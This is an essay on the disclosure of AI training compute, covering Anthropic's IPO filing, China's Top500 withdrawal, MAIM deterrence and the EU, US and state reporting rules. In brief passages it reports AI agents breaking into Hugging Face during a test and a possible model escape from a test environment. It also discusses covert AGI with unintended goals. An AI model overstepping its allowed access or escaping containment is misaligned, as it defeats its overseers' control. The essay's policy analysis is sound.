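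### Reasons to publish

Some companies do gain by talking about compute. xAI advertised Grok 3's scale with a vague claim of a tenfold increase in compute, which won the company credit while revealing very little.

DeepSeek benefited from publishing a low training cost for DeepSeek-V3, which impressed people because the model performed well. The companies with the most reason to publish are therefore those whose results look surprisingly good for the compute they used. If only such companies published, the available figures would make the industry look more efficient than it is.

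Releasing a model's weights also weakens the case for withholding its training compute, because outsiders then need only the number of training tokens to estimate it. A developer that withholds the token count still has a reason to withhold the compute figure, because readers could use it to calculate the token count. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training data. However, a token count does not identify the books in that data, so the lawsuits can explain only a little of the reluctance to disclose it.

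Companies that release model weights do not necessarily disclose much else. Among open-model developers in the 2025 index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100 across all subjects, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

### What stock-market filings reveal

Companies that want to sell shares to the public have to disclose much more about their finances, as MiniMax and Z.ai did in Hong Kong. In the United States, they can first submit a draft prospectus confidentially to the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had done so, and it filed the public version on October 26.

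Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* covers the computing figures in detail. It includes a lot of information about money but no FLOP total for any model.

| Item | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of serving customers, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion |
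| Main supply contracts | Amounts and dates for most |
| How it divides compute among training, research and serving | Not disclosed |
| Shares of each type of chip, or capacity in gigawatts | Not disclosed |
| Total future commitments | Left blank |

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the 2026 spending went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. This is closer to development compute than to training compute, and converting it to FLOP requires bold assumptions. If the money had bought H100-hours at the $2 that DeepSeek assumed, and the chips had run at 40% utilization, it would have paid for about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If final runs took 9.6 to 22.6% of that, the range Denain and Wu found at other companies, they would have used between 4 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. But this range is only a rough guide to scale and can't support a figure for any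 one model, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip at prices outsiders don't know and may have trained several models in that time.

Even the dollar totals are uncertain, because Anthropic left its total commitments blank. Forlini puts them at $542–567 billion. Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals and gets $782–807 billion, a sum that mixes guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential draft, of at least $518 billion over a decade. Much as with training compute, these totals do not all measure the same thing, because Anthropic gave most of the inputs and each outsider chose differently what to include.

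A company's secrets can also come out in another company's filing. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investor InterCapital, traces a contract worth $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus. Under the contract, Anthropic was renting capacity at the Colossus data centers, which xAI had built and SpaceX now owned. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the investment firm Augment, also notes that the contract appeared in SpaceX's filing while Anthropic's own was still confidential. By October the contract had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware.

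Anthropic also used its prospectus to present itself as thrifty, reporting that its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Investors care about this ratio, and Anthropic can publish it without revealing how much compute went into any model. OpenAI has also filed confidentially, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that it has delayed its listing until 2027, so the public may have to wait for comparable figures.

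### Whether publication speeds a race

A company might also argue that publishing the figure is dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. This argument holds only if rivals would learn something new from the figure and respond by spending more or taking less care. It is probably the best reading of OpenAI's appeal to safety as applied to compute, though OpenAI did not spell it out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to believe something similar about openness in general, and he explains why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030 and that, by default, it will keep the system secret for some months while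 using it to build more powerful ones.

Kokotajlo expects company leaders to fear that the public will turn against them and that competitors will race harder to catch up. Privately, they may also fear being shut down. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. These are predictions about future leaders' motives, so they are not evidence of why any company withholds a compute figure today.

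Kokotajlo's main objection to secrecy is that too few people would check the work. A few dozen insiders would have to judge whether the system had the goals its developers intended, under pressure and with little outside criticism. He thinks the most likely result is a system that its makers wrongly believe to be safe. If they were right about its safety, the same small group would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

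He no longer thinks secrecy adds much safety, because he expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Secrecy would then mainly keep the domestic public uninformed. He accepts that openness would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, and he says he is not confident in the argument.

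The argument depends on whether rivals are racing as hard as they can. Anthropic's prospectus offers some evidence that they are. According to thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But companies short of chips or money could still reallocate what they have, or raise more, after learning how much compute a competitor had used, especially if the total were far higher than anyone had guessed.

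Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish the test results of their best internal systems and their reasons for thinking those systems safe, and that they let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models while keeping the weights secret. He does not ask them to publish compute totals. A compute total would be a poor substitute for any of these measures. If an AI system were improving its successors through better algorithms and thousands of small experiments, the compute used in the final training run might not reveal it. A figure for development compute would give outsiders a better chance of noticing.

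## Why governments withhold or publish their computing figures

Few governments train AI models near the frontier, so they have few training-compute figures of their own to withhold. The figures they hold are mostly for computing capacity. A government knows the speed of the supercomputers in its own laboratories, including any that do classified work, and it may compile a national total from surveys of data centers. It may also hold training figures that companies have reported in confidence.

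The capacity of a government supercomputer reveals little about a country's ability to train AI models. LineShine, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, is the fastest machine on the main public ranking. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives its theoretical peak as 11 exaflops, or 11 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, in 16-bit arithmetic. About 11,000 H100 chips have the same peak. At 40% utilization, LineShine would take about 100 days to do the training computation for Llama 3.1 405B, which the Anthropic–Amazon data center at New Carlisle could do in 38 hours. Companies own the largest American AI data centers, so the US government could not keep their capacity secret without the owners' help or a law.

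### When revealing a capability pays

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied how states choose between concealing and revealing military capabilities that depend on secrecy. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes how the Soviets developed countermeasures after a spy ring told them about the tracking. The United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. A state may still have reason to reveal a capability, because a capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

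Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated, so that its owner loses less if it stops working, and when it is doubtful that the rival can respond with countermeasures. Both conditions held in 1983, when the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces would have been slow to change their procedures.

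Computing capacity fits Green and Long's theory imperfectly. They exclude ordinary weapons because a new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, and a supercomputer likewise runs just as fast after its owner publishes its speed. Publication can hurt the owner only if a rival responds, for example with export controls, matching investment or sabotage.

Export controls are a serious risk for a country that needs foreign chips or chipmaking equipment to build its next supercomputer. They matter much less to the United States, which publishes the speed, power use and chip type of El Capitan, a machine at one of its nuclear weapons laboratories. El Capitan's processors come from AMD, an American company, and no rival government can forbid AMD to sell them. The laboratory keeps its weapons work secret, but the machine's speed reveals little about that work.

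Countries also respond to a rival's computers by investing in their own. According to World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*, powerful Chinese and Japanese machines have regularly led the US Department of Energy and other agencies to push for more supercomputer funding. This gives a leading country a reason to withhold its figures. A state may sometimes want its rival to spend more, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that revealing selected weapons can lead an opponent to waste money. But a rival that bought more computers would probably waste little, because computers have so many uses.

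Fear of sabotage is a weaker reason to withhold a national computing total than to hide which site does the most important work. An attacker needs to know where a data center is and how to damage it, and a national total reveals neither.

Publication can also bring prestige, and with it funding and scientific users. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* quotes Jack Dongarra, a University of Tennessee computer scientist who co-founded the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, as recalling that a place in the top ten used to be "a trophy a country had to boast about". Deterrence is a less convincing motive for publishing compute, because a fast computer is a threat only once its owner has used it to produce something dangerous.

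### China's withdrawal from the Top500

The Top500 list has appeared every June and November since about 1993, and entry is voluntary. An operator runs the Linpack benchmark, which measures how fast a machine solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and submits the result.

According to The Express Tribune (2026), China first took the top place in 2010, and the last time it held it before the withdrawal was in 2017, with Sunway TaihuLight. In November 2019 China also had the most machines on the list, with 228 to the United States' 117, according to *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), an article in the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen.

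Over the same period, the United States restricted sales to China's supercomputer builders, mainly by adding them to the Entity List. Suppliers need a license to sell American technology to the foreign organizations on this list. The Commerce Department added four Chinese supercomputing institutions in 2015, five organizations including the manufacturer Sugon in 2019, and seven more in April 2021, among them the national supercomputing centers in Wuxi and Shenzhen.

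The first US sanctions did not make China secretive about its supercomputers. TaihuLight, which uses Chinese processors, took first place on the TOP500 list in 2016, a year after those sanctions, and China still had many entries in 2019. If sanctions caused China's later withdrawal from the list, it was probably because they accumulated or began to reach the companies that designed China's own chips.

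Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting Linpack results. Jon Peddie Research's *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) dates the last one to 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says the fastest systems disappeared around 2021, and The Express Tribune gives 2023. The dates may differ because the largest machines stopped appearing before the smaller ones.

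At least two very large Chinese machines, OceanLight in Wuxi and Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, never appeared on the Top500 list. Outsiders know of them from scientific papers that their users entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post, in *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, that the list's organizers had received no benchmark runs from either. He also thought a third machine might be in operation.

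Speeds reported in scientific papers are a poor substitute for benchmark results. Elektroniktidningen credits both machines with 1.3 exaflops and concludes that they would have ranked third and fourth on the November 2025 list. But *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) describes OceanLight's speed as a peak, and machines never reach their peak on Linpack. El Capitan reaches 66% of its peak and LineShine 80%. At those rates, a machine with a peak of 1.3 exaflops would score between 0.86 and 1.04 exaflops, which would place it between third and fifth if it were the only addition to the list.

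The best evidence about China's motives comes from people involved. A Chinese scientist on the project told the South China Morning Post, in *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of the worsening relationship with the United States. The scientist was in a position to know, but spoke anonymously and without permission. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers told Dongarra they were not allowed to submit. This account is secondhand, but it comes from the people a ban would have applied to. It is better evidence that a ban existed than of the reason for it.

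Other explanations are inferences. In *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, Dongarra speculated in an interview with Ling that the United States might restrict more technology if China held first place. Elektroniktidningen states as fact that China stopped reporting because Washington blacklisted its suppliers whenever it announced a record machine. The timing fits, but neither account includes a statement from the officials who made the decision. A lack of capable machines is an unlikely explanation, given the scientific work researchers did on OceanLight and Tianhe-3.

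### Why one machine came back

In June 2026, the supercomputer LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place with a Linpack score of 2.198 exaflops, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan. But it ranked fourth on a test that uses less precise arithmetic and is closer to AI training, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

Its designers told Dongarra that they had built it without government funding and so felt free to submit it. This suggests that the restriction applied to machines built with public money. However, the machine is in a national supercomputing center, and outsiders cannot easily check who paid for it. Several journalists instead inferred that the entry was a message to Washington that sanctions had failed, which is also plausible.

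LineShine was also safer to reveal because its processors were designed in China. Tom's Hardware points out that the United States has no supply of Western components to cut off, and the Shenzhen center had already been on the Entity List for five years. Disclosure still carried some risk. In World Trade Scanner's article, Jimmy Goodrich, a policy researcher at the University of California, described China's access to ordinary processors as a loophole and called for tighter controls. He was responding mainly to the machine's design, although a modest speed might have caused less concern.

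The supercomputer's designers published its processor core count, memory, network and power use, but withheld the chip's manufacturer and production process. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* calls this the detail Washington would most want to know. Holmes (2020) recommends this kind of partial disclosure for weapons in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article. A state can show what its equipment can do while hiding the technical details that would help a rival respond.

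So far, LineShine looks more like an exception than a change of policy. In November 2026 it still ranked first, but TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) counts 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, which put China in seventh place.

China's count fell from 228 systems to 18 because old machines drop off as the minimum speed rises and China has submitted few replacements, so the fall doesn't measure its capacity. The list is also thinner for reasons other than secrecy. It gained only 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to hardware going to AI data centers instead. Companies seldom submit those data centers to the list. Goodrich told The Express Tribune that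 LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their systems.

### Official limits on computing data

The reported ban on Top500 submissions is the closest case here to a government restriction on computing figures, but none of these accounts quotes an official order. The reported ban also doesn't cover all computing figures, since China still publishes a national capacity total. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) gives that total as 2,592 exaflops for September 2026.

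A recent American decision concerns the rules for reviewing AI models rather than compute data. On August 1, 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before their release, and showed it only to selected companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy favors the largest developers, who know the rules while smaller ones have to guess. Neither case establishes that a government issued an order against publishing compute figures in 2025 or 2026, though such an order might itself be secret.

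### Whether secrecy makes conflict more likely

Governments may also misjudge each other if neither can see the other's progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that depends on avoiding such mistakes. Under MAIM, if one state aggressively tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this and so has less reason to try.

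Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written about government secrecy, objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe each other well enough for this to work. He gives four reasons:

- Chips, data centers and compute are unreliable measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much.
- A breakthrough may come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond.
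- Development takes place in many laboratories and at many sites.
- Spying to monitor a rival can look like stealing its methods, or turn into it.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Arnold also worries that the United States might miss a new model design and fail to act in time.

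False alarms could be common even with accurate intelligence. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 large build-ups of chips are bids for superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies classify each build-up correctly 90% of the time. They would catch 45 of the 50 dangerous projects but also flag 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare. Publishing total capacity would help little, because dangerous and harmless projects can use the same chips. Observers would need to know how each state was using them.

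Arnold's main example of a missed advance is DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 surprised American policymakers. The example supports his claim that compute is a weak guide to progress. It does not support the idea that withheld figures caused the surprise, because DeepSeek had published the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, in December 2024.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility could lead states to escalate too early, but reply that it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose stronger verification, for example by checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centers. They also expect the last stage, in which AI systems do AI research without human help, to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

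MAIM did not create the observability problem, as the reply says, but it depends more heavily on solving it than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss, whereas under MAIM a state has to act on its judgment of what a rival is about to achieve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states will act when a rival pulls ahead, but criticizes the plan's "unclear and unmonitorable red lines". Hendrycks and Khoja defend a red line at research by autonomous AI systems, but that research could run on the same chips that serve customers.

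The two sides also disagree about how a threat of sabotage would affect secrecy. Arnold thinks a threatened state would have good reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage would take resources away from research, and that refusing inspections would confirm a rival's suspicions. They hope the threat would push states toward transparency. Whether it would depends on how easily a state can hide what its chips are doing. A state can disguise this work much more easily than it can conceal the buildings where it happens.

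A published figure would also need outside checks, because a state that feared sabotage could understate it. Limited checks are possible between rivals. Dongarra inspected LineShine in Shenzhen, although its designers kept the chip's manufacturer secret. Inspectors under MAIM would have a harder job, because they would have to establish what a state was using its machines for as well as how fast they were.

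## Reporting to regulators without publication

European Union law requires developers to report their training compute to officials, who must keep it confidential. The United States started to build a similar system in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. California and New York have since passed laws that use training compute to determine which developers they cover, but do not require developers to report it.

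### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times as much. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the group.

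Article 53 of the Act also requires developers to keep fuller technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation includes the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption. For models below the threshold, the regulator has a right to the compute figure but may never have asked for it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

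In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on counting compute. Developers can calculate it from the model and its data or from the chips and their running time, and can report a best estimate that they believe is accurate to within 30%. The tolerance is realistic because the two methods' results differed by about a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. It leaves some doubt about whether a model near the threshold has crossed it, because one reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have taken 1.04 × 10²⁵.

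The regulator's figure can also be higher than an outside estimate for the same model, because the EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data. If outsiders put a model at 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its developer used another quarter of that to generate synthetic text, the official total would be 1.06 × 10²⁵ and the model would cross the threshold. Broad as it is, the rule leaves some cases unclear. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developers used models to generate entire practice environments for it, including tools, tasks and marking criteria. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all of a project's compute upstream of the final system. That would settle most such cases but require more record-keeping.

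Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information that they receive. Members of the public can request documents from EU institutions, but an institution can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests and there is no overriding public interest in disclosure.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to the same protection of trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission had published one by late 2026. Even a complete list would reveal little about compute. It would include both Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4, whose training run was probably far larger, without showing the difference. The Commission can also add models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a listed model may not have crossed that threshold.

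Companies that build products on a general-purpose model are also entitled to documentation, but theirs does not include compute. The public gets a summary of the training content, which helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, whereas no group with comparable legal rights needed the compute figure.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now request documentation, evaluate models and demand corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

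The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-content summary. Neither set appears to have focused on compute, though the Commission can use the same power to demand the documentation that contains compute figures. The Commission did not name the recipients, so the public will not know who they were unless someone involved discloses it.

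The training-content summaries suggest that a legal duty to publish compute figures might be weak until someone enforces it. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries seven months after the duty to do so began, although smaller developers had. Of the five summaries they assessed, four passed and Microsoft's failed. They suspect that the large companies were taking advantage of the year in which nobody could fine them.

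Confidential reporting can leave regulators with incomplete information. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe.

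Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That excuse is much weaker for compute, since a developer can hardly run tens of thousands of chips for months without knowing it. But compute reports would also arrive one model at a time, so someone at the AI Office would have to combine them to see a trend.

The Act may also miss models that a company never sells. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a dispute over whether the Act covers tests before a model reaches the market. Experts doubted that it did, while a Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. At that point, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. If the experts are right, a developer that used its largest model only inside the company might not have to give the Commission a training-compute figure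 for it.

### The American order that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers and owners of very large computing clusters. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Cluster owners had to report their clusters' location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center with fast internal connections, the peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100 chips.

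The order therefore explicitly required capacity figures. It required developers to provide information about training plans, security, ownership of the model's parameters and safety test results. It did not list total training compute, although a developer would have had to estimate it to know whether the reporting duty applied.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Companies would have reported any covered activity under way or planned for the next six months, and then answered the department's questions. The department expected the rule to cover at most about 15 companies. The rule was based on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets companies request confidential treatment of what they submit. Once a company asks, the government can publish the information only if the president decides that withholding it would harm national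 defense.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its reporting rule. The department had already run a pilot survey of companies, so some officials may have seen unpublished compute figures. If those figures had been published, researchers could still use them.

### State laws that use a threshold without asking for the figure

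California's SB 53 (29 September 2025, according to Alston Privacy) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell a state agency about serious incidents and the risks of models they use internally. None of these documents has to include a compute total. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years.

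Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's law. It requires developers to have safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it does not require them to report total training compute.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts three states with such laws. The third is presumably Illinois, with SB 315. ARI describes the state laws as requiring published safety frameworks and does not mention compute figures. This suggests, but does not prove, that Illinois does not require a compute figure.

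State officials can enforce a compute threshold without seeing a developer's compute figure. They only need to know whether the developer is above the threshold, and the developer makes that judgment first. When a company publishes a framework and cites the law, readers can infer that it has probably trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but they can't tell whether the total is just over the threshold or ten times higher.

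Some federal proposals rely less on compute. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the House's Frontier Act bases its audit duties on a company's revenue and resources. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Accountants already audit revenue, so a regulator can check it easily. But if lawmakers dropped compute thresholds altogether, officials would lose one of their main reasons to ask about compute.

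### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. The accord does not specify how evaluators should work. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Neither the Reuters article nor MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* mentions a commitment to report compute.

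MeriTalk reports that a federal task force is considering mandatory reporting. The task force, set up on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to make recommendations, until the start of February 2027. Clayton has said his priority is incidents, so any requirement may not cover compute.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced in March, would require companies to publish information about their foundation models under rules set by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, this would include details of the computing power used in training, and fully open-source models would be exempt. The FTC would decide whether "details" meant a FLOP total or something less specific. In September,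 Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a Senate measure that would also rely on the FTC.

A company might challenge such a law in court, as xAI is already doing with a California law that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data (Hattingh 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). If a court treated even a general description of training data as a trade secret, it could treat a FLOP total as one too.

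Under ARI's August blueprint, developers would report detailed figures to a government regulator, which would keep the filings confidential and publish an annual report on the industry as a whole. The blueprint would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every quarter, they would report how far AI systems had taken over their research, including the share of compute devoted to autonomous work. They would have four business days to report a major change. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a later ARI proposal, from October, that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

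| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Compute information reported | What the public would see about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk | Notice of crossing; training compute on request | At most, which models have systemic risk |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations; clusters of 10²⁰ per second | Training activities; capacity of clusters | Nothing by default |
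| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | None | At most, that a developer is covered |
| ARI blueprint (August 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $100 million in spending | Share used for autonomous work | Whatever the annual aggregate report includes |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (bill) | Not a fixed FLOP total in the sponsors' summary | Computing power used in training | The same information |

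### What confidentiality protects and what it costs

A regulator that collects figures confidentially can demand details that would be unwise to publish, such as the locations of clusters, and can make every company count compute the same way. A compulsory confidential dataset could therefore be better than the selective figures that companies publish voluntarily.

However, the public has to take its quality on trust. If the AI Office accepted an implausible figure, university researchers could not notice the mistake. They also could not check whether officials had applied the threshold equally to European and American companies, and they would have no series of figures from which to measure growth. Virkkunen's account of the incidents shows that outsiders sometimes know things the regulator doesn't.

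Supporters of publication can also point to past openness. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 and Google's 2022 research on how compute, data and model design relate to performance. The industry grew quickly in those years, so openness was evidently compatible with growth. Whether it would be compatible with today's competition is less clear, because far more money now depends on small leads.

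A regulator could publish totals for the whole industry, as ARI proposes for research automation, but this protects companies poorly when there are only a few. If three developers reported a combined 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one that used 3 × 10²⁶ could subtract its own figure and learn that the other two used 6 × 10²⁶ between them. With only two developers, each would learn the other's exact figure. Publishing a broad range, or waiting a year, would reveal less to rivals and still show researchers roughly how fast the total was growing.

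### Auditing how companies divide their compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research and development, safety research, serving customers and other uses, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He considers publication ideal but less necessary than verification, and describes his confidence in the argument as medium.

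He wants companies or governments to be able to slow AI development in a way that others can verify. He argues that limiting training runs alone would not be enough, because researchers could keep improving their algorithms with smaller experiments. Those improvements would accumulate unused, so progress could jump when someone finally approved a large run, and rivals might steal them in the meantime. Auditors would therefore have to examine all of a company's compute, including the experiments that a figure for the final training run leaves out.

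Readers who don't want to slow AI down have less reason to accept that argument, but they could still use the data. A series of audited figures would show whether companies were moving their chips from serving customers to research. Outsiders can now only guess at this from financial accounts.

Percentages alone could mislead regulators. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and uses 30% of them for research. A year later it has 2.5 million and uses 20%. The research share has fallen by a third, but its research compute has grown from 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. The disclosure would need to include total capacity, or at least an index of its growth, and companies might resist that more strongly than publishing the shares.

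Categorizing the work is also difficult. Making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research or as product development, and a company under public pressure would be tempted to choose the more flattering label. Auditors could apply the same definitions to every company and inspect samples of the work. Some classifications would still be arbitrary, but a large shift from serving customers to research should be visible under any sensible definitions. Lifland also notes that a model deployed for outside customers could be doing AI research whose results return to the company, so auditors would have to check more than who was using the model.

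Lifland argues that auditors must be able to rule out two kinds of dishonesty, in which a company misdescribes the work on chips they can see or leaves other chips out of its inventory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that could be verified now or in the near future, partly because chips are measurable and only a few companies have enough of them. I find this more convincing for the amount than for the allocation. An auditor can check an inventory against purchases and electricity use, but two very different jobs can look alike from outside the machine, and looking inside may expose what the company wants to protect.

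Companies could reasonably object that even a broad breakdown would reveal something about their strategy to rivals, since a sudden rise in research use might show that a new model was on the way. Delaying publication would help. The breakdown would also reveal less new information about companies that sell shares, because outsiders can already estimate part of it from the accounts, as they did with Anthropic's prospectus.

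### Where trade secrets end

The companies' negotiations with outside evaluators show that it may be hard to agree on what auditors can publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed.

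Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications if they have worked with the company before, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over whole reports but does remove confidential information, and that evaluators can say whether it made major cuts. A contract Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

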